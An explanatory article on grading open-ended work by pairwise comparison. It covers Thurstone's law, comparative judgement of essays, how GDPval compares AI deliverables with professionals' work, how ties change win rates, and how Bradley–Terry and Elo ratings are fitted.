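# Pairwise preference comparisons and win rates against professional work

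## What a pairwise comparison is and why open-ended work is graded this way

A pairwise comparison is a judgment of which of two pieces of work on the same task is better. Psychologists have long used such judgments to measure qualities that instruments can't, such as how good a handwriting sample is, and exam researchers have tried them on school essays. AI developers and independent testers now use them to grade AI systems on open-ended work, which includes legal memos, slide decks, sales forecasts and other tasks with many acceptable answers. A judge sees two versions, often one from an AI system and one from a professional or a rival system, and picks the better one. An AI system's win rate is the share of comparisons its work wins.

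One task from GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional assignments, shows why open-ended work is graded by pairwise comparison. The testing company Artificial Analysis prints the task in full on the page for its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*. The AI system acts as a touring band's sound technician and must draw a one-page stage plot, the diagram a band sends ahead to show each venue's crew where everything goes. The band has five musicians, including two lead singers who wear in-ear monitors but also like to hear their vocals from loudspeakers on the floor. The drummer also sings, wears no earpiece, and needs a floor monitor at about the ten o'clock position. The bass player also plays accordion and acoustic guitar, and each of those needs its own connection box. The plot must show all of this with icons, with the front of the stage at the bottom of the page and numbered lists of inputs and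 outputs at the top.

A checklist can grade part of a stage plot, such as whether the page is in landscape and whether the floor monitors are numbered counterclockwise from stage right. But a plot could pass every such check and still be so cluttered that a stagehand misreads it, while a tour manager might prefer to send another that has one misnumbered output. An answer key doesn't help, because two competent technicians would not draw the same picture. A pass/fail test would give an adequate plot and an excellent one the same grade. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) note that the experts who graded these deliverables (the finished files that a worker hands over) often weighed structure, style, format, aesthetics and relevance as well as correctness.

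### Scores, rubrics and comparisons

The simplest grade is an absolute score, where the judge gives a single plot, say, 7 out of 10. Each piece of work needs only one look, and scores from different tasks can be averaged. But scores from different judges are comparable only if the judges share a scale, and often they don't. Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of methods for grading written legal answers, describes a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. On a reliability scale with a maximum of 1, a single professor's grades reached .58 and the average of all 17 reached .96. In a German mock exam, 15 or 16 graders marked each script using the model solution, yet the highest and lowest grades for a script differed by an average of 6.47 points on an 18-point scale.

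A rubric is a list of criteria the judge uses to score one piece of work without comparing it with another. For the stage plot, the judge might add a point for the landscape page, add another for the drummer's monitor being in the right place, and subtract one for a missing label. Anyone can then see where the points came from and dispute any of them. For this reason, Nagl argues that rubrics should be the default for legal exams, where German law entitles candidates to the essential reasons for their grade. However, experts have to spell out in advance what counts as quality. If the rubric omits "readable from two metres away", a plot earns no points for being readable at that distance.

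A pairwise comparison needs neither a rating scale nor a checklist. The judge only decides which of two plots is better, and can weigh clutter against a misnumbered output as a working technician would. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) adds that the task is simple enough for people without training and generally detects finer differences than direct rating. The method also has no ceiling, because once AI systems beat the professionals' work nearly every time, the evaluator can replace that work with a stronger baseline, as Patwardhan and colleagues point out.

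Pairwise comparison has considerable drawbacks. A verdict without reasons can't be audited point by point. It is also purely relative, so the better of two unusable plots still wins. And the number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of works. Ten plots make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950.

### From handwriting samples to school essays

The theory behind the method comes from Louis Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, started from the fact that a person who compares the same two handwriting samples more than once does not always pick the same one. He proposed that the excellence a judge perceives in a sample varies around a typical value, following a bell curve. Because of this variation, the better sample wins almost every time when the two are far apart in quality but often loses when they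 are close. The share of judgments that a sample wins therefore measures how far apart the two are.

In full, the law is

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

Here S₁ and S₂ are the two samples' positions on the quality scale, σ₁ and σ₂ are the sizes of their fluctuations, and r is the correlation between those fluctuations. x₁₂ is the share of judgments in favour of sample 1, converted into standard deviations on a normal curve. If the fluctuations are equal in size and independent, the formula simplifies to S₁ − S₂ = 1.414 x₁₂, with the size of the fluctuation as the unit. A sample that wins half the time is then equal in quality to the other, one that wins 76% of the time is one unit better, and one that wins 92% is two units better.

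Thurstone recommended this short version only for "rather coarse scaling". In *The Measurement of Value* he also called the unit "frankly subjective", while noting that the method allows checks of internal consistency. For example, if A is one unit above B, and B is one unit above C, then A should beat C about 92% of the time, and a researcher can check whether it does. Most researchers today use the Bradley–Terry model, which replaces the bell curve with a similar curve that is easier to compute.

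Exam researchers took up pairwise comparison in the 1990s to check whether different exams were equally demanding, and from the early 2000s some promoted it as a replacement for marking, according to *Marking reliability studies 2017*, a report by Holmes, Black and Morin for Ofqual, England's exam regulator. The method is appealing because a harsh examiner and a lenient one may differ by ten marks on every essay and still agree about which of two essays is better.

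To test how reliable the results are, Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, re-analysed 101 sets of comparisons, about three quarters of them from education. They randomly split the judges of each set into two groups, computed a scale from each group's verdicts and correlated the two scales. The median correlation was .79. A more widely reported statistic, which estimates how much of the spread in scores reflects real differences rather than error, had a median of .91. About ten comparisons per item were generally enough for reliable results. Software that chooses each new pair based on earlier verdicts inflates the second statistic.

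Those figures pool many verdicts. A single comparison is quick but noisy. Walland and Benton (2026), in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, had 15 examiners compare 150 English essays by 16-year-olds. Reliability was only .38 with four comparisons per essay, .75 with ten and .87 with nearly 19. Each comparison took 3.65 minutes, against 8.92 for an ordinary mark, but so many were needed that the method was slower overall. For 1,000 essays, ten comparisons each would take 304 hours, against 149 for ordinary single marking. A simplified mark scheme with three examiners per essay would take 157 hours and did about as well as the comparisons, although the reliability figures for the two methods are not strictly comparable.

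### Do people really compare better than they score?

Advocates of comparison often say that people are better at comparing than at scoring. Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022), in *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, found that the education literature rarely supports this with more than a citation of Thurstone or of the psychologist Donald Laming. Thurstone's judges could take in a handwriting sample almost at a glance, but a judge comparing two long essays may have to recall the first after reading the second, and may fall back on the private standard that the method was supposed to make unnecessary. Laming held that all judgments are comparisons, but added that they are "little better than ordinal".

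Benton and Gallacher (2018), in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, suggest that the benefit of pairwise comparison comes from collecting many judgments and from statistics that cancel out examiners' harshness, rather than from seeing two essays side by side. They had 150 essays that 17 examiners had each marked conventionally, and a separate study in which other examiners had compared the same essays in pairs. For each pair in that study, they picked as the winner whichever essay one of the 17 had given the higher mark. They then ran these results through the same statistical model as the real comparisons. The resulting scores predicted the pupils' results in other English assessments about as well as scores from the real comparisons did.

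Results are more favourable to comparison in newer studies that collected both kinds of judgment from the same pool of experts. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 experts both rate and compare 150 Chinese paintings. Agreement between the experts' rankings, on a scale from 0 to 1, was .795 when they compared and .697 when they rated, and the researchers report that the advantage remained when they equalised the number of judgments. This is in tension with the essay result. The rating scale may be part of the explanation, because an expert with five possible scores cannot rank 50 paintings without many ties, whereas the essay markers had 40 marks to use. Comparisons alone gave only an order, so the team still needed ratings to say how good the top painting was.

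The test closest to professional AI work is *JudgmentBench*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026). They instructed an AI model to write answers to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality. 51 lawyers judged the answers either with a rubric or in pairs. A single comparison favoured the answer from the higher level 66.9% of the time, against 54.2% for rubric scores. Pooled comparisons recovered the intended order almost perfectly (an average rank correlation of .908, where 1 is perfect), while pooled rubric scores barely recovered it (.150). Comparing answers also took less than half as long as scoring them with a rubric.

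A serious problem is that the better answers were usually longer. When returning lawyers judged 300 pairs in which the researchers had reversed which answer was longer, the results implied that about 66% of the comparisons' edge over chance was associated with length. Thorough legal work does tend to run long, so not all of that is bias, but some of the speed and accuracy may come from lawyers choosing the longer document. There is a strong case that comparison produces a usable ranking from experts who do not share a scale, provided there are enough verdicts to pool, but that ranking may not reflect the qualities a client would pay for.

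### How the method reached AI

In AI, comparisons became important for training before they became a standard way of grading. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a person compares two short stretches of an AI system's behaviour and says which is better, and the system learns to behave in ways the person would prefer. Researchers therefore did not have to write a formula for good behaviour. Developers later applied the same idea to language models, and Yang and colleagues describe it as a standard tool.

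From 2023 pairwise comparisons moved into public testing. Chatbot Arena let visitors vote between two anonymous AI answers, a format now known as a preference arena. Researchers also began to use AI models as judges. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) cites the early finding that GPT-4's verdicts matched human preferences more than 80% of the time. Models, like people, seem to have difficulty with absolute scores. In *WebDevJudge* (2025), a test of AI judges on web development, they did consistently better when they compared two answers than when they graded one. In 2025 GDPval compared AI output with the work of experienced professionals, using experts from the same occupation as judges.

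### Win rates and the treatment of ties

The judge is whoever makes the comparison, whether an expert, a member of the public or an AI model. The baseline is the work that a model's output is compared against. In GDPval, the baseline is a professional's deliverable. Artificial Analysis instead compares AI models with each other on GDPval tasks, and reports ratings relative to one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which it fixes at 1600 points. A win rate means little without its baseline, because beating a weak model 70% of the time is very different from beating a veteran technician that often.

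Ties complicate the arithmetic. Suppose a judge compares an AI system's work with a professional's on ten tasks, and the AI system's work wins five, ties two and loses three. Three ways of counting give three results:

| Treatment of ties | Sum for the AI system | AI system | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tie counts for nothing (win rate) | 5 ÷ 10 | 50% | 30% |
| A tie counts as half a win | (5 + 1) ÷ 10 | 60% | 40% |
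| A tie counts as a win (win-or-tie rate) | (5 + 2) ÷ 10 | 70% | 50% |

The middle row is the only one where the two sides add up to 100% and where 50% means that they are level. Two equally good competitors who tie a fifth of the time would each have a win rate of 40% and a win-or-tie rate of 60%, so the weaker side can have a win-or-tie rate slightly above 50%. Some researchers avoid the problem by forbidding ties, as Walland and Benton did with their examiners. A judge who sees no difference then has to guess, and the guess is recorded as a preference.

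## Running a blind comparison against professionals: how GDPval works and what it found

GDPval's judges compare an AI system's deliverable with a professional's. How the researchers choose the work, whom they find to do it and what they show the judges can each affect the score. Patwardhan and colleagues describe each choice in enough detail to follow.

### Choosing the work

The GDPval team chose the nine sectors that each made up more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024, including finance, healthcare, manufacturing and government. It assigned each occupation to the sector that employs the largest share of its workers, which put private detectives under retail trade. It then picked the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay in each sector. Retail trade has only four on the final list, so the total is 44 occupations.

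The team used O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that breaks occupations down into tasks, to decide which occupations were mostly digital. The AI model GPT-4o labelled each task as digital or not. An occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60% of its work, weighted by how relevant, important and frequent they are. The list includes lawyers and accountants, as well as registered nurses and recreation workers, who do much of their work away from a desk. GDPval covers only the work they do at a computer, so its comparison of AI with nurses applies only to paperwork.

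A different selection rule would have changed the list of occupations. Ranking by total pay favours occupations that are large or well paid, while ranking by number of workers would have included more low-paid ones. The 220 tasks that OpenAI has released also cover only 208 of the 1,470 O\*NET tasks within the chosen occupations, or about 14%.

The team could also have collected finished jobs instead of writing tasks. The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, uses projects that freelancers had completed for paying clients, mostly multimedia work such as product animations. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, put the best score on that benchmark at 4% in February 2026, when the best score on GDPval was 74%. For both benchmarks, human experts compared AI work with a person's. Realism explains only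 part of the gap, because the freelance projects also took people longer (29 hours on average, against 7 for GDPval) and many needed design software that the AI systems couldn't run in the test environment.

### The professionals and their deliverables

OpenAI required its experts to have at least four years of experience in the occupation, and they averaged 14. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. OpenAI accepted fewer than one applicant in ten and had at least five experts for each occupation.

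A GDPval task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and a professional's deliverable. Patwardhan and colleagues show an example on their conference poster, in which the AI system acts as a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii. New members can stay on the property while they buy or build a home, and the concierge team handles the reservations. The AI system receives one document listing the steps and another with screenshots, and must use them to produce a professionally branded PDF that teaches the team how to enter a reservation. Its PDF is then compared with one made by a professional.

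According to Gizmodo, the professional in each comparison is the person who wrote the task. This gives the human side an advantage. A concierge who writes "professionally branded" knows what the club's documents look like and which mistakes new staff make, while the AI system has only the request and the files. The professional may also unintentionally write a request that fits the deliverable they already have.

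Weak incentives could have the opposite effect. Patwardhan and colleagues write that they compensated the experts well, but give no amount. Brand and Burnham warn that task creators without a good enough incentive may leave out some of the nuance of real work, and their deliverables could lack it too. It is also unclear how closely those deliverables resemble work that a client accepted. Patwardhan and colleagues describe the tasks as built from actual work products, whereas Brand and Burnham class them as devised by experts. By contrast, clients had paid an average of $600 for the freelancers' projects in the Remote Labor Index.

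The human baseline could be harder to beat than ordinary professional work because its author knew what the request meant, or easier because no customer was waiting for the result. The published design does not show which effect is larger.

### Reviewing the tasks

The full set contains 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. Each task went through at least three human reviews, and five on average. First, a generalist checked that the task met the project's requirements. Then someone from the occupation checked that it was typical of the job and that a colleague could complete it with the material provided. A third reviewer worked with the task's author until it met the team's standard. OpenAI's models also flagged possible problems, such as a missing file or a request that seemed to take only five minutes, but the experts could overrule them.

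This process seems to have produced clear tasks, since the experts who later graded the deliverables rated 89% of the open tasks as well specified. It is harder to know whether the tasks are typical. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* gives the example of two recreation workers, one who runs a camp and spends the day on activities and equipment rentals, and another who works at a city community centre and mostly schedules rooms and does paperwork. They would write different sets of "representative" tasks. Experts gave the open tasks an average of 4.5 out of 5 for representativeness, but a reviewer can confirm that a task occurs in the job without knowing how much of the job such tasks make up. Most reviewers also came from the same pool as the task writers.

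GDPval requires that a colleague be able to complete each task from the supplied material. This keeps the comparison fair, because otherwise the task's author would win through private knowledge. But it also rules out work that depends on knowing the client, the office or past budget disputes. GDPval further excludes tasks that require personal data, proprietary software or communication with other people. APEX-Agents, a benchmark of banking, consulting and legal tasks, instead mixes the relevant documents with files from unrelated projects, so the AI system has to find what it needs.

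Some tasks also become outdated. Brand and Burnham found that over half of GDPval's tasks involve research and depend on live access to the web. In two of the public tasks, a link in the request no longer worked. They estimate that about 5% of tasks assume a date that has since passed. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, including what to expect. An AI system that attempts it in 2026 can look up what happened, but the professional's deliverable isn't updated. An evaluator could prevent this by giving every system the same saved copy of the web. Replacing dated tasks would also work, but it would make new scores harder to compare with old ones.

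### What the judges see

For the published comparisons, OpenAI used the 220 open tasks, five for each occupation, and recruited additional experts as judges. A judge from the relevant occupation received the request, the reference files and two or more unlabeled deliverables, then ranked the deliverables and wrote a justification. Each comparison took over an hour on average. OpenAI also offers an automated grader as a cheaper substitute, but recommends human experts.

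An hour is long enough to open the files and check the sums, which a visitor to a public voting site rarely does. But the verdict also depends on what the judge is looking for. One concierge might choose a more attractive PDF that leaves out a step, while another might choose the complete one with the ugly cover. Brand and Burnham point out that OpenAI does not explain what it did, if anything, to make judges think like a paying customer instead of reacting to superficial qualities. The Remote Labor Index at least instructs judges to take the perspective of a reasonable client.

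Experts may also have been able to infer where a deliverable came from even with the labels removed, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge. The team deleted model names from filenames but did not change style or content. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Anthropic's Claude frequently wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. The team also suggests that weaker models' work was easier to tell apart from a human's.

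Recognizing the AI's work could bias a judge in either direction. A judge who resents AI might mark its work down, and one who expects a machine to get the arithmetic right might not check it. Rewriting every deliverable in a neutral style would hide the source, but it would also remove part of what judges are supposed to assess, because clients care how a document reads. Judges could instead be asked, after giving their verdict, to guess which deliverable came from an AI system. The blinding worked if their guesses are no better than chance, but better guesses are harder to interpret, because a judge may have identified the AI's work by its poor quality.

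The AI models did not all have the same tools, either. OpenAI ran Claude through Anthropic's ordinary web interface so that it could use a new feature for creating files. OpenAI gave its own models web search, a code interpreter and extra software libraries. This matters little to whether a given product can match a professional, but small gaps between models may come from their tools.

### Nine verdicts per task

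Each model attempted each task three times, and three judges compared each attempt with the professional's deliverable. That makes nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. Each comparison takes over an hour, so grading a single model takes roughly a working year of expert time.

With repeated attempts, the score reflects a model's typical work, not its best. Using three judges reduces the influence of any one person's taste. But all nine comparisons use the same human deliverable. If the concierge's PDF is weak, an AI system can win all nine for that reason, and adding more judges would not fix the problem.

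A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a model scores about 50%. If all nine verdicts on a task were independent of each other, the evaluator could count every comparison separately. If the nine verdicts always agreed, each task would in effect supply only one. The true margin of error lies somewhere between those extremes:

| Result for | Tasks | Comparisons | 95% margin if verdicts are independent | 95% margin if verdicts on a task always agree |
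|---|---|---|---|---|
| All open tasks | 220 | 1,980 | ±2 points | ±7 points |
| One sector with five occupations | 25 | 225 | ±7 points | ±20 points |
| One occupation | 5 | 45 | ±15 points | ±44 points |

The overall score is therefore fairly reliable, but a claim about a single occupation, such as "AI now beats editors", is based on five tasks and is close to anecdotal.

### What OpenAI found in September 2025

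OpenAI tested seven models. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with a win-or-tie rate of 47.6%. Of OpenAI's models, GPT-4o had a win rate of 12.5% and GPT-5 had 39.0%. Patwardhan and colleagues define these two rates as leaving out ties.

Right after the 47.6%, the GDPval paper says that models' deliverables outperformed or matched the humans' in "just over half the tasks". The two statements seem to conflict, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The second might count tasks instead of comparisons. Claude could win or tie most of the nine comparisons on 115 of the 220 tasks, which is just over half, and still fall short of half of all comparisons if it lost badly on the rest. The sentence might also credit a task to AI if any of the seven models did well on it. Or it could be a slip, since the professional's deliverable was better in 52.4% of Claude's comparisons, which is also just over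 half. The 47.6% is safer to quote because it refers to a specific model and method of counting.

The strongest models came close to the professionals in government, retail trade and wholesale trade, but every model had a low win rate in some other sectors. Transformer describes the results more favourably, saying that Claude Opus 4.1 came very close to human performance in nearly all sectors. The margins of 7 to 20 points per sector could support either description. Transformer also reports that judges usually preferred the work of both GPT-5 and Claude to that of human software developers.

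Transformer's explanation is that AI did well when the request contained all the context, and less well in occupations that depend on relationships or on working out what a client really wants. This is plausible, but GDPval is a poor test of it because the review process had already removed most of the tasks that lacked full context. Even the tasks for sales agents and social workers were self-contained computer work.

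### From 47.6% to 84.9%

Scores rose quickly. Fortune (2025) reported in December that GPT-5.2 had met or exceeded human experts 70.9% of the time. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had the top score, 74%. In March, The Next Web (2026) reported 83% for GPT-5.4, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* confirms that the figure includes ties. In April, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

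| Published | Model | Win-or-tie rate | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% | Experts in the occupation, nine comparisons per task |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 70.9% | Human experts, number not stated |
| By February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | Human experts, number not stated |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | Not stated in the launch post |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | Not stated in the launch post |

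The last column shows a weakness of the series. OpenAI published the full procedure only for the first row. Brand and Burnham describe GDPval's method as human expert judgment, but note that the number of judges in the later evaluations is unknown. In its posts for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, OpenAI gives the percentages without naming the judges. The shared benchmark name suggests the same procedure, but changing the pool of judges or their instructions could shift the score by several points even if the models stayed the same.

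OpenAI ran GPT-5.4 at its "xhigh" reasoning setting and GPT-5.2 at a slightly lower one, so the 12-point jump between them partly reflects extra computation.

Dated tasks can explain only a little of the rise. If about 5% of tasks give newer models the benefit of hindsight, turning all of them from losses into wins would raise the score by about 5 points, but it rose by 37 points from Claude Opus 4.1 to GPT-5.5. The effect of familiarity with the 220 tasks is harder to estimate, since OpenAI has made them public and any developer can practise on them. Even so, flaws in the measurement alone are very unlikely to explain a rise this large in seven months.

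Patwardhan and colleagues still write in the abstract of the 2026 conference version that the best models are "approaching industry experts", which is the September 2025 result. On their poster for the same conference, they write that updated models match or exceed expert quality, with a top score of roughly 74%.

The official figures changed after April. In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gave no win-or-tie rate against professionals. It instead reported ratings from GDPval-AA, in which Artificial Analysis compares AI models with each other on the public tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1,747.8 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 1,759.6. As of February 2026, the judge was also an AI model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Because GDPval-AA includes no human deliverables, nobody can convert its ratings into win rates against professionals. The results tables in OpenAI's September 2026 launch post, *GPT-6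 Astra*, have no GDPval row.

The most recent official comparison with human work in these launch posts is GPT-5.5's 84.9%. OpenAI has since released two stronger generations, which would probably score higher on the same tasks, but the posts contain no figures to confirm this.

### What parity with experts means

The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 Thinking and Pro combining coding, reasoning, and computer use* describes OpenAI's chart of these scores, in which a dashed line at 50% marks the industry experts' level. The scores are win-or-tie rates, in which ties count for both sides, so a model can cross the line while still losing more often than it wins. The line is therefore in the wrong place for showing whether a model has caught up with the experts.

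The split between wins and ties shows how much depends on this. In Brand and Burnham's figures, GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of its comparisons and tied 14%, while the ordinary GPT-5.2 won 50% and tied 21%:

| | GPT-5.2 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI system's work better | 60% | 50% |
| Tie | 14% | 21% |
| Professional's work better | 26% | 29% |
| Win-or-tie rate | 74% | 71% |
| Score with a tie as half a win | 67% | 60.5% |

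The two models are almost level on win-or-tie rate but ten points apart on win rate. Epoch AI, the research institute that published Brand and Burnham's review, shows the win rate by default on its GDPval page and offers the win-or-tie rate in a menu. The same model can therefore correctly appear as "50%" in one place and "71%" in another.

Both versions of GPT-5.2 were past parity however ties are counted, because judges preferred their work to the professional's about twice as often as the reverse. The same is almost certainly true of GPT-5.5, which lost only 15.1% of its comparisons and would have had to tie about 70% of them to be level. Claude Opus 4.1 was below parity however ties are counted, though the gap was small enough that an unlucky sample of tasks could explain some of it.

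An average win rate of 50% across 44 occupations, which is exact parity, can describe very different systems. One model might be about as good as the professional on every task, while another might be far better on half of them and useless on the rest. An employer could hand the second model the tasks it does well right away, but would have to keep people for the others.

Each GDPval task has one human deliverable, made by the same person who wrote the request. A model that matches that deliverable has not necessarily matched a typical member of the occupation, let alone the best. An evaluator could measure the difference by having a second professional do each task from the written request and entering the result in the same blind comparison. If these second professionals scored only 40%, counting a tie as half a win, then 40% would be the level of an ordinary professional working under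 the same conditions as the AI system, and models would have reached that level before they reached 50%. A score of 60% would mean that the original deliverables were weak and that the published scores overstate how well the models compare with ordinary professionals.

Such a check would take a lot of time, but not a disproportionate amount. At 7 hours per task, the 220 deliverables would take about 1,540 hours to produce, which is less than the expert time needed to grade one model. The judges would also need time for the extra comparisons.

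### Does a win rate have a ceiling?

Patwardhan and colleagues list "no upper limit" among GDPval's advantages, since an evaluator can always bring in a stronger baseline. But Brand and Burnham call the ceiling on win rates unclear, because some tasks may leave little room to improve on the human deliverable, so they prefer to count ties.

Brand and Burnham have the stronger argument when the baseline is fixed. One GDPval task asks for an email that answers a question about the Thrift Savings Plan, the US government's retirement scheme for its employees. An email that is correct, clear and polite is hard to improve on, so even a flawless AI system should be expected to do no better than tie on this task.

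Counting ties as successes is only a partial fix, because judges do not always declare a tie when two pieces of work are equally good. Suppose that an AI system does perfect work on every task, and that the human deliverable is also perfect on one task in five. The system wins every comparison on the other four fifths. On the remaining fifth, judges call a tie 20% of the time and otherwise pick a side at random. The system would then win 88% of all comparisons, tie 4% and lose 8%, for a win-or-tie rate of 92%, even though it never made a mistake. These numbers are invented, but any test with noisy judges and some unbeatable deliverables has a similar ceiling.

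There is some evidence that recorded losses include such cases. When OpenAI had other experts review comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, 23% of their ratings favoured the model's version. GPT-5.5 lost 15% of its comparisons. If the same share applied there, three or four of those 15 percentage points would be open to dispute, as would some of its wins.

The recent scores are consistent with a ceiling but don't prove there is one. GPT-5.5 scored only 1.9 points higher than GPT-5.4. The Pro versions of both models scored slightly below the standard ones, at 82.3% and 82.0%, although they are more expensive and OpenAI sells them for harder work. But the two models launched only seven weeks apart, and differences of one or two points are within the margin of error. To find out whether there is a ceiling, an evaluator would have to read the judges' justifications for the remaining losses and check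 whether they describe real faults.

Replacing the baseline gets around part of the problem. If GPT-5.5's deliverables took the place of the professionals', a better model would again have room to improve on the baseline in most tasks, and scores would start again from around 50%. But a score of 60% against GPT-5.5 would not directly compare the model with professionals. To make that comparison, the evaluator has to assume that a model which beats GPT-5.5 would also beat whoever GPT-5.5 beats, and judges' preferences do not always work that way. A stronger baseline also doesn't help when both deliverables are already perfect. Judges would still pick either of two perfect emails about a retirement plan about half the time, so the evaluator needs harder tasks.

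## Turning comparisons into ratings

Evaluators need ratings when models have faced different opponents, because a model that wins 60% of its comparisons against weak rivals may be worse than one that wins 45% against strong ones. A rating is a single number that accounts for the strength of a model's opponents. Ratings rest on the assumption that if model A usually beats model B, and B usually beats model C, then A will usually beat C. Artificial Analysis and the best-known public preference arena both compute ratings with the Bradley–Terry model.

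### One strength per competitor

Suppose model A beats model B with odds of 2 to 1, and B beats model C with odds of 3 to 1. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that odds multiply, so A should beat C with odds of 6 to 1. If this rule holds for every three competitors, one number each is enough to work out every win probability. Give C a strength of 1, and give each other competitor a strength equal to its odds against C. B then has a strength of 3 and A a strength of 6, and the ratio between them returns the 2 to 1 that the example started with. For any two competitors i and j with strengths πᵢ and πⱼ,

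P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

Statisticians usually work with the logarithm of the strength, θ = ln π, because ratios then become differences:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo proposed this model in 1929, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, according to *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (Huang, Sun and Yang, 2026). Its predictions are very close to those of Thurstone's law. If A beats B 76% of the time and B beats C 76% of the time, Bradley–Terry predicts that A beats C 91% of the time, and Thurstone's law predicts 92%. The predictions differ much only when one side nearly always wins.

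Describing each model by a single strength is a strong assumption. The strength of a model that is excellent at spreadsheets and poor at letters depends on the mix of tasks. And if A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, no set of strengths can reproduce the results.

### Fitting three models by hand

In practice the evaluator has to estimate the models' strengths from the judges' verdicts. Suppose judges compare three models, A, B and C, 20 times per pair, with no ties. A beats B 14 times to 6, B beats C 12 times to 8, and A beats C 15 times to 5. In total A has 29 wins, B has 18 and C has 13.

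For any proposed strengths, the model gives a probability for this exact set of results, called the likelihood. It is the product of the probabilities of all 60 verdicts:

L = p(AB)¹⁴ · p(BA)⁶ · p(BC)¹² · p(CB)⁸ · p(AC)¹⁵ · p(CA)⁵

Here p(AB) is the probability that A beats B. The best estimate is the set of strengths that maximises L. Computers maximise the logarithm of L instead, which turns the product into a sum. Huang and colleagues note that this sum is a concave function of θ, so a search that keeps climbing can't get stuck on a lower peak. They add that only differences in θ affect the predictions. Doubling every strength leaves the predictions the same, so the evaluator has to fix one value, such as the strength of C or the average.

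At the maximum, each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. A simple way to find the strengths is therefore to start with equal ones, predict each model's wins, multiply each strength by actual wins divided by predicted wins, and repeat the last two steps. In *Who can we trust?*, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) derive the corresponding condition for judges that give probabilities instead of plain verdicts.

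| Round | Strengths of A, B, C | Predicted wins of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 20.0, 20.0, 20.0 |
| 1 | 1.45, 0.90, 0.65 | 26.2, 19.3, 14.6 |
| 2 | 1.61, 0.84, 0.58 | 27.8, 18.7, 13.5 |
| 3 | 1.68, 0.81, 0.56 | 28.5, 18.3, 13.2 |
| Final | 1.73, 0.78, 0.54 | 29.0, 18.0, 13.0 |

In the first round, A's strength becomes 29/20 = 1.45. With the final strengths, the observed results are about 100 times as likely as they would be if the three models were equal. The predictions for single pairs differ slightly from the data. A is predicted to beat B 68.9% of the time, compared with 70% in the data, and to beat C 76.1% of the time, compared with 75%. The predictions usually can't match all three pairs' win rates exactly because only two gaps between strengths can vary independently.

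Here, ranking by rating gives the same order as ranking by total wins, as it always does when every pair meets equally often. Fitting ratings is more useful when some pairs meet more often than others.

### The Elo scale

Few leaderboards print θ. They use the scale that Arpad Elo devised for chess, where a lead of d points gives a win probability of

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Multiplying θ by 400/ln 10 (about 173.7) and adding any constant converts it to the Elo scale. In the example, A is 138 points above B, and B is 63 points above C. If C is set at 1000, B is at 1063 and A is at 1201. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, by Arena researchers Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, calls this change of scale "purely cosmetic".

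| Lead in points | Expected win rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 50 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |
| 800 | 99.0% |

Only the difference between two ratings on the same scale is meaningful, so ratings of 1500 on two different leaderboards may reflect very different levels of performance.

### Updating after each match, or fitting everything at once

Chess federations don't refit all of history after every game. They update the two players' ratings:

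new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. The expected result comes from the formula above, and K sets how far one game can move a rating. Updating ratings after each game is convenient for chess, where games take place all over the world and players improve or decline, but it makes the final ratings depend on the order of the games.

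If two models, A and B, both start at 1000 with K = 32 and each wins two of their four comparisons, their final Elo ratings depend on the order of the wins. If A wins the first two and B the last two, A ends at about 995 and B at about 1005. If B's wins come first, the ratings are reversed. The Bradley–Terry fit gives the models equal ratings in both cases because it uses only the number of wins.

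The arena's founders ran into this problem. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports that ratings from the chess method varied too much, even after the team tuned K. The team then shuffled the votes into 1,000 different orders and combined the results, which made the scores stable but the confidence intervals too wide. In December 2023 it switched to a Bradley–Terry fit of all the votes, which suited the arena because it had the full record and because most AI models, unlike chess players, don't change after release.

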